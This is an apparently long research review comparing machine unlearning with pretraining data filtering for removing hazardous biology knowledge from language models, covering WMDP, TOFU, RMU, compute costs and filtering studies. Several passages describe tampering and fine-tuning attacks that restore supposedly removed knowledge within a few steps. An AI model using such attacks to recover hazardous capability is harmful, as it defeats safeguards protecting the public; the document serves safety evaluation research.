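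Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a forget passage $x$ during unlearning, and $f_{\text{target}}(x)$ is the probability it gave before. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how far the model can change. As the passage becomes much less likely than it was, $\sigma$ approaches 1, its logarithm approaches 0, and the loss levels off, so the pressure to change the weights fades. The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound and can keep falling while the model breaks down.

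Plain NPO still failed in the news task. Like gradient ascent, it scored zero on both the forgotten articles and the articles the model should have remembered. The retrained model scored 33.1 on questions about the forgotten articles, so the methods didn't need to reach zero. With the penalty on changed predictions, NPO scored 45.4 on the articles it should have remembered, against 55.0 for the retrained model. But it also scored 49.0 on the forgotten ones, so it had forgotten much less than it should have. The unlearned models also became less useful as the forget set grew to 3.3 million tokens and as more deletion requests came in.

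These experiments needed more hardware than TOFU's but still ran on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. An update of 65,536 tokens took between 4.14 and 9.11 seconds, depending on the method. At that rate, even the slowest method would take less than 20 minutes to go through the news forget set ten times. A researcher with a new loss function could add it to the code, run it on the same two models within a morning and add the results to the table.

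### How fast the literature grew

Bogen and colleagues counted unlearning papers on arXiv, where most machine learning researchers post their work before or alongside formal publication. They searched for "model forgetting" and for any word beginning with "unlearn". By 4 December 2024, they had found 810 papers, going back to 1997. Only 20 were from before 2016, and three were from 2017. The 428 papers from 2024 outnumbered those from all earlier years together.

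The count covers unlearning in all kinds of models, and much of that literature is about image classifiers, image generators, recommendation systems, or models that many devices train together. The search would also pick up papers on the separate subject of "unlearnable examples", which are data altered so that models can't learn from them. It would miss papers on editing facts or erasing concepts that don't use either search term, as well as technical reports and law articles posted elsewhere. At least 106 of the papers mention European privacy law or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. The number about removing dangerous knowledge from language models must therefore be far below 810.

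It is also hard to say how much of the growth in 2024 came from the benchmarks. Research on language models was growing quickly overall, and some of the year's unlearning papers were unrelated to them. No matching count exists for filtering, and one would be difficult to make because almost everyone who pretrains a model filters the text for quality and may mention it in the paper. The two method papers that reused TOFU's models or recipe are better evidence that the benchmarks affected what researchers did, although there are only two.

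### Filtering before 2025

Research on filtering in these years was mostly about toxic language. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at Cohere, a company that develops language models, described one method in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021). They wrote a set of phrases expressing harmful views, then used an existing model to estimate how likely each phrase was to follow each document in the corpus. They removed the documents that made the phrases most likely and trained on what was left. The resulting models produced less harmful text but did slightly worse on standard language-modelling tests.

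Li and colleagues cited this paper when they mentioned filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining data. But it targeted hateful and abusive text, and a filter that catches insults won't necessarily catch a virology protocol, which can be dangerous without containing any abusive language.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, removed toxic text from web data at DeepMind and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The models became less toxic, but the researchers' detoxification methods, including filtering, also made them worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects.

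Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), a team from universities and companies including Google, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They found that removing toxic text made a model less likely to produce it but also worse at recognising it. They also left out whole categories of text, such as biomedical papers, and measured what the model lost, which was closer to filtering knowledge. But they wanted to know which sources were worth including, so they saw a drop in biomedical knowledge as a drawback.

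In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), a team mainly from universities, worked on a much smaller scale, training models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. They tried several ways to reduce toxic language and leaks of personal information, including filtering. They got better results by keeping the bad text, labelling it as bad, and then asking the finished model for the good kind.

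By the $6PD$ formula, training one of these models takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, only about 25 times as much as a long RMU run. So academics had enough compute for some filtering experiments before 2025, and at least one group ran them. A model that small can learn to be offensive, but it would probably do no better than chance on WMDP.

The filtering studies also had no shared starting model like TOFU's. Each team chose its own corpus, model size and measure of harm. A researcher with a better toxicity filter couldn't apply it to Welbl and colleagues' finished model and compare the results with theirs, but had to pretrain a new model to test it.

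## Whether cost explains the preference for unlearning

The cost explanation implies that if pretraining a 7B model had been as cheap as fine-tuning one, and nothing else had been different, researchers would have published far more filtering experiments for every unlearning paper. The huge gap in compute between the two kinds of experiment makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because researchers may have had other reasons to prefer unlearning that would have applied even if GPUs were free.

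If cost explains the preference for unlearning, then unlearning should also have attracted less interest for small models, which cost almost nothing to retrain.

### What researchers said about cost

Khandelwal and colleagues come closest to stating the cost explanation outright when they remark that academic groups skip controlled pretraining experiments. They list "data diets" among the subjects that labs find too expensive to study, and a filtering study is an experiment on a model's data diet. But they present this in their introduction as common knowledge and give no count of abandoned projects.

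The survey by Khandelwal and colleagues offers some support for the cost explanation. In it, 66% of respondents rated their computing cluster 3 or less out of 5, and Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that most would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. The ratings may be weak evidence for that, since several respondents were complaining about queues. Respondents who want more GPUs also wouldn't necessarily use them to test pretraining data filters.

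Li and colleagues' remark that most users have no say in pretraining only partly supports the idea that lack of access explains the preference for unlearning. In their proposal, the company behind a closed model does the unlearning. That company chooses its own pretraining data, so lack of access can't be its reason for preferring unlearning. The remark describes the researchers' own position fairly well, though, since they worked on Zephyr and Yi, which other organisations had pretrained.

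Bogen and colleagues say more directly that retraining a generative model without the unwanted data is often prohibitively expensive, and that this expense motivated the search for cheaper methods. But they mean the expense to a developer who would have to rebuild a product. A company with plenty of GPUs for research could still want unlearning, because it can't rebuild its main model every time someone complains. The cost hypothesis concerns a researcher's expense in comparing two models, which makes filtering hard to study.

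### Requests that arrive after training

The best-documented rival explanation is that many reasons for removing data only come up once a model exists. The clearest case is a request under the right to be forgotten in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Machine learning researchers commonly assume that this right covers trained models as well as databases, although Bogen and colleagues say the question is still open.

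Bogen and colleagues counted 106 unlearning papers that mention the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in the abstract, all from 2020 to 2024. They give this as 13.1% of the 790 papers posted since 2016, but 106 is 13.4% of 790, and 13.1% is its share of all 810 papers in the count. Either figure is a minimum, because they didn't search the full texts. The share is also a rough measure of motive, since some researchers surely cite the law because papers on unlearning usually do, and others may care about deletion requests without naming the law in the abstract.

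Copyright complaints may also come only after a model's release, when a rights holder discovers that it can reproduce a book or a cartoon character. Bogen and colleagues discuss unlearning as a possible way to handle the resulting takedown requests. They doubt that it would work well, because no program can decide which outputs are legally "substantially similar" to a protected work.

Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *AI model disgorgement*, make the case from a company's point of view. All four authors had posts at Amazon Web Services. They list personal data, copyrighted material, toxic text and badly annotated data as problems that a developer may discover late. They consider retraining after each discovery impractical, partly because of the expense, especially if small requests keep coming. But they also point out that even a model retrained on identical data can behave differently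 from the old one and break software that customers have built around it, a problem that would remain even if GPUs were free.

*Pristine Models* (2026) describes a method for isolating restricted concepts while an image generator is still in pretraining. The method reduces the model's accuracy on those concepts to zero, and the paper reports better results than with the unlearning methods it tested. It still concludes that developers will need unlearning, because new restrictions may emerge after pretraining.

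The argument is much less convincing for dangerous knowledge. A developer knows before pretraining that it doesn't want to help anyone make a virus more transmissible, the list of worrying topics changes little from one model to the next, and people don't file deletion requests for laboratory protocols. Deletion requests can explain why unlearning methods already existed when researchers began to worry about language models and bioweapons, and why Li and colleagues had several earlier methods to compare theirs with. But they don't explain why unlearning was the right method for the new problem. Researchers may have used it because it was already available, which is a common reason for choosing a method and has little to do with the price of GPUs.

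### Unlearning where retraining takes minutes

Image classifiers are a fairly good test of whether limited compute explains the preference for unlearning, because many are small enough to retrain in minutes. If researchers took up unlearning because they lacked the compute to train models from scratch, they should have had little interest in using it on these classifiers.

A 2023 competition asked entrants to take a small model that guesses a person's age from a photograph of their face and make it forget some of the people in its training data. It compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones, and drew 1,121 teams with members from 72 countries (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*). The organisers limited each entry to roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take, since a slower method would be pointless in practice.

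Unlearning can save very little time. The method in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation* (2024) takes 0.68 seconds to remove one class from a model that recognises handwritten digits, compared with 71 seconds to retrain the model without that class. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, retraining takes about eight minutes. Those savings are too small to justify a new algorithm, but these models are presumably stand-ins for larger ones that a company couldn't afford to retrain. The expense to developers therefore still motivates the work, but the expense to researchers doesn't, since they have just retrained the model themselves.

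The same literature also supports the hypothesis that compute limits explain the preference for unlearning. To judge an unlearning method, researchers who work on small classifiers routinely train a second model from scratch without the unwanted images, which amounts to a small filtering experiment. *Deep Unlearning* (2023) calls this model its gold standard. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) treats it as the ideal solution and obtains it by training one type of network for 400 passes over the data and another for 1,500.

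Researchers do less of their own training when the datasets are larger. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, *Deep Unlearning* starts from models downloaded with a standard software library. For WMDP, Li and colleagues dropped the retrained model and used the score expected from guessing as their target. Researchers trained the comparison model when it took minutes, but not when it would have taken weeks. Cost therefore explains why studies of dangerous knowledge lack this comparison much better than it explains why unlearning is popular.

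### Researchers at companies that pretrain models

If cost was the main obstacle to filtering, staff at companies that pretrain large models should have been the least attracted to unlearning. Yet the competition report has fifteen authors, eight of them with a Google affiliation. Achille and colleagues worked at Amazon. Bogen and colleagues include people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research, although their paper mostly warns about what unlearning can't do, so it shows interest in the subject more than enthusiasm for it. WMDP came mainly from researchers at universities, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, but one author was at xAI, which trains its own models.

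This evidence doesn't fit a simple split between poor academics who study unlearning and rich companies that study filtering, but it doesn't refute the cost hypothesis either. A Google affiliation doesn't guarantee a pretraining budget, and in the 2021 survey by Lee, Puerto and colleagues, company researchers had no clear advantage in GPUs over academics except at the very top of the range. Companies also receive the deletion requests, so their researchers have a more direct reason than most academics to study unlearning. The researchers at DeepMind, Cohere and Google who studied filtering before 2025 were mostly interested in toxic language.

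Companies may also have preferred filtering in practice without publishing anything about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that most frontier labs use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. O'Brien and colleagues cite several developers that had mentioned it publicly by 2025. None gave precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was, or how they checked that removing it worked. So some of the imbalance between unlearning and filtering is only in what people published.

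It's hard to say how much cost explains the preference for unlearning. A company that removes virology papers from its next model's training data has filtered the data, but it hasn't run a filtering experiment unless it also trains an unfiltered model for comparison. A second model of that size would be very expensive, and the company wouldn't recover the expense by selling it. Some developers may therefore have filtered for years without knowing precisely what the filter did. The reason would again be cost, even at companies with thousands of GPUs.

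### The fine-tuning objection

Li and colleagues' other objection to filtering, that fine-tuning can restore the knowledge, seems unrelated to research budgets. If they had believed that filtering was futile against anyone with fine-tuning access, they would have had no reason to test it even with free GPUs. A company can also repeat unlearning, but not filtering, after a customer has fine-tuned its model.

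The strength of the objection depends on how much fine-tuning the user needs. If a few dozen steps are enough, filtering is useless against this kind of attack, but if it takes weeks and a large collection of specialist text, filtering would stop many people. Li and colleagues gave no measurement, and they would have needed a filtered model to make one. The objection was not about cost, but the price of pretraining may be why it wasn't tested.

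O'Brien and colleagues eventually ran the test, and their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. They concede that this isn't very much, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text to train on. As evidence, they cite the more than $200,000 that Li and colleagues spent on WMDP, and suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable help from experts.

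This probably overstates the attacker's costs. Li and colleagues give $200,000 as the cost of developing the questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The biology forget set consists of published papers, which are cheap to download, though knowing which ones to look for takes expertise. Dangerous material may also be much harder to assemble than WMDP's harmless substitute. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that nobody understands very well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the attack's success.

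### Labels and second attempts

Unlearning also seems to require much less labelling. A filter has to sort every document in the corpus, while an unlearning method needs only a sample of text to forget and a sample to keep. Achille and colleagues note that modern training collections are far too large for people to inspect each item. To filter, developers must also predict which documents will teach the model something harmful, and a model may infer a dangerous procedure from several documents that look harmless on their own. With unlearning, developers can first see what the model does and then suppress it. On a related point, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes unlearning as promising because it works directly on the model's representations of dangerous knowledge.

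The difference in labelling is smaller than this suggests, because people don't have to label the corpus themselves. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents. Experts labelled the biology examples, and a language model labelled the general text. The classifier then sorted the flagged documents in the corpus without further human help. Since their keyword list came from Li and colleagues' forget set, the two methods could share much of the expert work.

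Researchers are also trying to build forget sets without experts. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) replaces the usual forget sets for biology and cybersecurity with synthetic textbooks, and tests them on two downloaded models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. This would make unlearning even cheaper, but developers can also use generated examples to build a filter, as O'Brien and colleagues already did for their classifier.

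Bad labels are a more serious problem for filtering than for unlearning. If a forget set contains the wrong papers, the researcher finds out in an afternoon and tries again. A filter may remove too much, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and some of the damage will only become visible after pretraining. This favours unlearning, but only because a second attempt at unlearning takes so much less compute. The argument that unlearning is easier to adjust is therefore largely a restatement of the cost hypothesis.

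### Novelty and open corpora

Filtering may also have looked too simple to be worth a paper. *UnUnlearning* (2024) points out that, under the classic definitions, a model that never trained on some piece of knowledge has unlearned it perfectly "by construction", and that no unlearning method could do better. A finding that follows from the definition is hard to publish, and the papers on image classifiers are titled after their new algorithms and include the model trained without the unwanted images only as a row in the results table. Researchers who delete documents and train as usual may have more trouble showing a contribution than those who invent a new loss function.

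The evidence for this is all indirect, and the argument only covers a perfect filter. Researchers have to train models to find out how many relevant documents a real filter can miss before the model learns the subject anyway, what else the model loses, and how long an attacker needs to teach the subject back to it. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues published a filtering paper in 2021 that introduced a new way to choose the documents, so filtering work can have some novelty. Still, a PhD student choosing between a familiar type of paper that takes two weeks and an unfamiliar one that takes several months could easily be influenced by both cost and novelty, and even asking the student would make it difficult to separate the two.

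A shortage of open training text is a less convincing explanation. Researchers need a corpus to filter, and the developers of the best models rarely publish theirs. O'Brien and colleagues used DCLM, a large open collection of web text that came out only in 2024. But the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, had been public since the end of 2020. It was less carefully selected than DCLM, which would matter for training the best possible 7B model, but it would have been good enough for comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one.

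Hardware didn't rule out small experiments either. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four RTX 3090s can train the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia on its full 300 billion tokens in about six days, so a filtered model and its control would take less than two weeks. Four A100s would need about three days per model. These estimates assume 2024 software, and the runs would have been slower in 2021, but a model of that size didn't need 300 billion tokens. A researcher could have used medicine as the subject, as Glarou and Jaggi later did.

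The prediction that academics would run filtering experiments once they could afford them mostly fails, since many had the hardware for years and few used it this way. Supporters of the cost hypothesis can reply that academics overestimated the price, as Khandelwal and colleagues suspect they do for pretraining in general. Supporters can also point out that the experiments academics could afford wouldn't have convinced people working on dangerous knowledge, because after 2024 the accepted test was WMDP, which a model with 160 million parameters would have failed with or without a filter.

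### What $200,000 could have bought

The cost of WMDP itself counts against the cost hypothesis. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on its 4,157 questions, or about $48 each. O'Brien and colleagues' compute contract works out to at most about $114,000 per pretraining run, so a group could have trained a filtered 6.9B model and its unfiltered control for roughly what the benchmark cost. The WMDP consortium could raise the money for a filtering experiment, but it built a benchmark and tested unlearning instead.

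There are some good reasons for how Li and colleagues spent their money. The $114,000 figure comes from a study published in 2025, and the same run may well have cost more when they were planning their study. Their money paid for the time of academics and technical consultants, and a funder who will pay biosecurity experts won't necessarily pay for GPUs. A long pretraining run also needs engineers who know how to keep it going. Without the benchmark questions, there would have been no good way to tell the two models apart, so it made sense to write the benchmark first. O'Brien and colleagues later used it to test their filters, so the money helped filtering research too.

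Even so, the episode suggests that cost limited individual researchers much more than it limited the field. A student with four GPUs can't pretrain a 6.9B model, so cost is enough to explain why that student would choose unlearning over filtering at that scale. Across the field, however, O'Brien and colleagues' entire $476,000 contract comes to about $1,100 for each of the 428 unlearning papers that Bogen and colleagues counted in 2024. Many of those papers have nothing to do with language models, but the sum is still small for a research area of that size.

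No one could have collected $1,100 from each group. Whoever trains a matching pair of filtered and unfiltered models pays the whole bill, and everyone else can then use them for free. An academic group with a single eight-GPU server would have had to give it up for five months to train the pair, and might have got one paper in return. Most groups could do better by publishing several unlearning papers in the same time. Filtering could therefore stay out of reach for academics even though the field could easily have paid for it, because the full cost fell on whichever group went first. Once that group releases its checkpoints, other researchers can compare an unlearned model with a filtered one using only a download and a few GPU-hours.

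## What the missing comparison did to the unlearning literature

In 2024, researchers working on hazardous knowledge had no such checkpoints to download. *Position* (Thaker, Hu et al., 2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, says the "gold standard" for judging an unlearned model is to compare it with one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. It adds that this is usually infeasible for language models, because outsiders often can't get the training data, and retraining would take a lot of compute even if they could. Most researchers therefore compared unlearned models with the original model and with each other.

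### Better than RMU, but by how much?

These comparisons can show which of two methods works better, but not how close either one comes to filtering.

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 70% on a set of hazardous questions. A lab applies unlearning method A to one copy of it and method B to another, and both copies drop to 27%. The lab then fine-tunes both copies on the same biology papers for the same number of steps. Copy A recovers to 66% and copy B to 58%, so method B is better, and the lab can publish that result.

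Suppose another group now pretrains the same model on filtered text and gives it the same fine-tuning. If the filtered model ends up at 56%, the biology papers can teach an ignorant model nearly everything that came back in copy B. Method B would then be almost as good as filtering, for a tiny fraction of the cost. If the filtered model only reaches 32%, most of what came back in copy B was probably there all along. One way to put a number on this is to calculate how much of filtering's protection each method provides:

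$$\text{share} = \frac{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{method}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{filtered}}}$$

Each $s$ is a score after the fine-tuning, and the example assumes that the original model stays at 70%.

| Invented results | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Score after fine-tuning | 66% | 58% |
| Share of filtering's protection, if the filtered model reaches 56% | 29% | 86% |
| Share of filtering's protection, if the filtered model reaches 32% | 11% | 32% |

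Method B beats method A whatever the filtered model scores. But a developer planning its next model might skip the filter if the filtered model reached 56%, and would have good reason to use it if the filtered model reached only 32%. More comparisons between A and B wouldn't settle whether to filter. A real method that beat RMU by five points after an attack would have the same problem, because nobody could say whether five points was most of the remaining gap to filtering or very little of it.

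### What a low score means

Li and colleagues thought that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacked the knowledge to help with malicious use, and they took 25%, the score expected from guessing, as the target. But O'Brien and colleagues later trained models on filtered text, and these still scored 40% to 41% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 53% for the model trained on unfiltered text. The filters may have missed some relevant documents, but the questions also contain clues to the answers. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models, given the four possible answers without the question, chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. So a model can know very little virology and still score well above 25%.

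This makes scores close to 25% look odd, because an unlearned model with such a score isn't using clues that even an ignorant model could use. Unlearning has probably disrupted how it handles anything that resembles the forget set, which would fit how RMU works. A filtered model's score would have suggested early on that 25% was the wrong target for ignorance, although researchers didn't need a filtered model to find the clues.

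Thaker and colleagues found more direct evidence of this disruption. They replaced one of the wrong answers in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the biology forget set. The right answer was still there, so the change shouldn't have mattered, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions. RMU had lowered the model's accuracy on the unmodified MMLU by only one point, but with the altered questions the RMU model's accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points across MMLU, to nearly chance. A version of RMU with extra training to make it more robust did worse than chance in every category they reported.

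TOFU does have a comparison model, and Thaker and colleagues used it to show what an unlearned model should do with a mixed request. They paired a question about a forgotten author with one about an author the model should remember. The comparison model, which had never seen the forgotten author, made up an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. The unlearned models tended to treat both authors the same way. One of TOFU's own methods, which trains the model to give answers like "I'm not sure", led it to refuse both questions. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions and scrambles them before the model processes them. In one example it let both questions through and the model answered both correctly, although more often the model refused both. Gradient ascent, which does worse on the standard test, was the least affected by the pairing.

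A filter can also do well on these benchmarks without making the model forget anything. Thaker and colleagues wrote one that searches TOFU questions and answers for the forgotten authors' names and returns a refusal if it finds a match. It was right at least 99.7% of the time. For WMDP, they trained a classifier on half of the test questions to recognise hazardous ones. On the other half, using the classifier lowered biology accuracy to 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2%.

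ECO's classifier relied on an even simpler cue, the line that the standard evaluation program puts above each question to name its topic. Many of the harmless topics included the word "college", while the hazardous ones didn't. When Thaker and colleagues removed that line, the classifier from the first version of the ECO paper was right only 37% of the time. They blame the design of the benchmarks more than the researchers who used them.

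### Whether the knowledge comes back

Another way to check for hidden knowledge is to tamper with the unlearned model and see what knowledge returns. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 1,600 passages from the WMDP biology forget set. They saved eight versions of the model for each method as the unlearning progressed and added one public model, for a total of 65. They then tried eleven ways to recover the knowledge, five that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

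They rated each method before the attacks with an unlearning score:

$$S_{\text{unlearn}} = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (U_0 - U)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

$W_0$ and $W$ are the accuracies on WMDP's biology questions before and after unlearning. $U_0$ and $U$ are the matching averages over three general tests, with half of the weight on MT-Bench, the conversation test. The ideal score is 1, for a model that guesses on hazardous biology and is as good as before at everything else. Some of the results were:

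| Method | WMDP biology before attacks | After the strongest tampering attack | MT-Bench (maximum 1) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 71% | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) and representation rerouting are newer than RMU and have higher unlearning scores. After the strongest tampering attack, though, the ELM and representation rerouting models both had more of the biology knowledge than the RMU model.

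Fine-tuning was especially effective. With at most 16 steps and 128 examples per run, it raised the biology score by over 30 points for every method that had left the model working well. A single step raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR was much more resistant, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its score by more than ten points, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation.

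Most of these results are convincing without a filtered model. A few training steps on 128 examples can't teach a model much virology, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. Longer attacks are harder to interpret. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that the number of steps a model's score takes to recover doesn't show whether the model still had the knowledge or learned it again. They call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with relearning tests.

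A filtered model would provide that baseline. Deeb and Roger considered filtering the data and pretraining again impractical because the datasets are so large, so they designed a test that doesn't require it. The test uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made the model unlearn all of these facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and asked about the remaining fifth. If the model can answer those questions again, the information must still have been in the weights, because the retraining couldn't have supplied it.

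They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Three of their four sets of facts came from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP after they had removed those that overlapped. The fourth was a list of invented people with random birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. They adjusted each method so that it cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on the material it should keep, then calculated

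$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

on the fifth of the facts left out of the retraining. For the facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This sounds slightly worse for unlearning than it is, because guessing alone gives a recovery rate well above zero. If the original model scored 60%, for example, guessing at 25% would count as 42% recovery. But 88% recovery would mean a score of about 53%, so most of the missing knowledge would still have returned.

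Deeb and Roger checked that their test could detect hidden knowledge by building a model that certainly had some. They taught it the invented birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Its accuracy on those years dropped to 35%, and their retraining brought it back to 83%. The test can still miss knowledge if a method hides each fact separately, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove removal.

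The birth years gave a different result in the main experiment. The recovery rate was under 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Deeb and Roger also had a proper comparison for the birth years, because they could retrain a copy of Llama that had never learned them in the same way. That copy got at most 31.2% on the birth years left out of the retraining. If the model that knew them scored close to 100%, a recovery rate under 35% is close to the rate for a model that never knew them.

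They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make facts learned that way easier to remove. They had only one set of such facts, but the result is a reason for caution about TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to teach the model everything it later has to forget. They therefore recommend testing unlearning on knowledge from pretraining. Thaker and colleagues instead suggest that researchers focus on knowledge from fine-tuning, because they have enough compute to repeat that stage and get an accurate baseline. Both recommendations make sense, because a researcher who couldn't pretrain a model had to choose between a realistic test with no comparison model and a less realistic test with one.

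### The same few models and questions

Thaker and colleagues also looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public list of research on language models. Of these, 82% tested unlearning with one set of questions the model should fail and another it should still answer. The benchmarks TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. Papers that used any of the five most popular benchmarks had received about 80% of all citations to the 72 papers. Thaker and colleagues note that the list may reflect its curator's interests.

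Some papers tested for hazardous knowledge only with WMDP, even though Li and colleagues had warned that this could create "a false sense of model safety". An outside researcher who reads several such papers may think that different teams have confirmed a result when they have all used the same questions.

Six papers from 2024 and early 2025 illustrate the usual set-up. They are some of the papers that shaped the field, not a representative sample.

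| Paper | Models | Hardware | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues (TOFU) | Llama-2-7B, Phi-1.5 | Two A6000s | Four simple methods; a copy fine-tuned without the forgotten authors |
| Li and colleagues (WMDP) | Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B | One A100, for an automated attack | Original model; three earlier methods |
| Shi, Lee and colleagues (MUSE) | Llama-2 7B, ICLM-7B | Eight A40s | Eight methods; a copy fine-tuned only on the retain text |
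| Thaker and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, a model fine-tuned on TOFU | None in main text | Original model; for TOFU, a copy that never saw the forgotten authors |
| Deeb and Roger | Mainly Llama 3 8B | None in main text | Original model after the same retraining; for birth years, a copy that never learned them |
| Che and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None in main text | Original model; eight methods against each other |

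None of the six used a model pretrained without the unwanted text. Where a comparison model hadn't seen that text, it was because the researchers had left the text out of the fine-tuning data.

The baseline was missing partly because of the price of pretraining and partly because of the choice of models. Meta hasn't published the training text for Llama 2 or Llama 3, so an outsider with unlimited GPUs still couldn't train a matching filtered Llama. Using the Pythia models would have avoided this problem, but would have left fewer published unlearning results to compare with.

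Concentrating on a few models also had advantages. Che and colleagues could compare eight methods fairly because they ran all eight on one model with the same data. They released 64 of their models so that others could test them. But they acknowledge that other models may behave differently.

### Image classifiers had the baseline

Research on image classifiers shows how much a retrained model helps, because retraining them takes very little compute. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) reviewed 49 papers on unlearning in image classifiers, published in leading conferences and journals between 2019 and 2024. It found code for 57.1% of the papers and none for 30.6%, and the other 12.2% were purely theoretical. Of the 28 papers with code, 12 had full instructions for running it, 14 had partial instructions and two had none. Some of the code needed debugging before it would run.

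One study tested 23 unlearning methods on six different forgetting tasks using two GPUs, with a retrained model as the standard. Even methods that had won competitions worked well on some tasks and badly on others. Earlier papers had mostly used the two simplest kinds of task, forgetting random images or a whole class, and had used different models, data and measures.

A comparison model that takes little compute to train doesn't guarantee reliable research, because researchers can still choose easy tasks or leave out their code. The missing filtering baseline therefore can't explain all the weaknesses of language-model unlearning. But Li, Thuraisingham and Wei could at least measure how far each method's results were from those of retraining, which nobody could do for RMU.

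### What filtering studies took from unlearning

Unlearning research also produced much of what later filtering studies needed. O'Brien and colleagues reused the WMDP forget set and questions. They also trained their classifier on examples of harmless biology, using papers from the general biology collection that Li and colleagues had assembled as a possible retain set for RMU.

O'Brien and colleagues also took their tests from this literature. Che and colleagues had found that representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, was the best of the eight methods by their score, so O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering against it. They also adapted an attack on the models' activations from the same study. Earlier studies had shown that short fine-tuning attacks could defeat existing safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues listed ten of these studies, in which the longest attack took 3,000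 steps. They therefore knew that 16 steps would be too easy a test for their own models, and went up to 10,000.

Some of the evidence against unlearning also matters less for closed models, where an attacker can usually change only the prompt. Che and colleagues tried five prompt attacks on every model, and the best result raised the biology score from 26% to 28% with representation rerouting and from 26% to 34% with RMU. Other prompts might work better, and Che and colleagues recommend tampering tests even for closed models because they give a more cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt could do. Still, a company that doesn't let customers fine-tune its model could reasonably find these unlearning methods useful.

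Unlearning, unlike filtering, also works on an already trained model, so a company can get two models from one pretraining run. Li and colleagues suggest offering the unlearned version to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security researchers. With filtering, the company would have to train a second model or find another way to supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a restricted database that the model can search, since their filtered models could use information in the prompt.

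## The filtering studies by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

In August 2025, two groups published a comparison that unlearning research had lacked, between models pretrained on filtered text and models pretrained on unfiltered text. Both groups tested their models for dangerous knowledge. One group, O'Brien and colleagues, came from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds and studies open language models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The other was at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Only O'Brien and colleagues also attacked their models to see how easily someone could teach them what the filter had removed.

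### A blocklist and a classifier

O'Brien's group had more than 400 million documents to sort. To build a blocklist of key terms, they first gave 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set to Llama 3.3 70B and prompted it to pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. They then prompted it to confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept the rest of the forget set's papers to test the filter.

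Some of the terms were still common throughout biology. To remove these, they compared the forget set with a collection of general biology papers and kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in the forget set. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "betaarterivirus suid 1", "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics".

The blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test, but when the test included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share must be lower in a real corpus, where documents about dangerous biology are much rarer.

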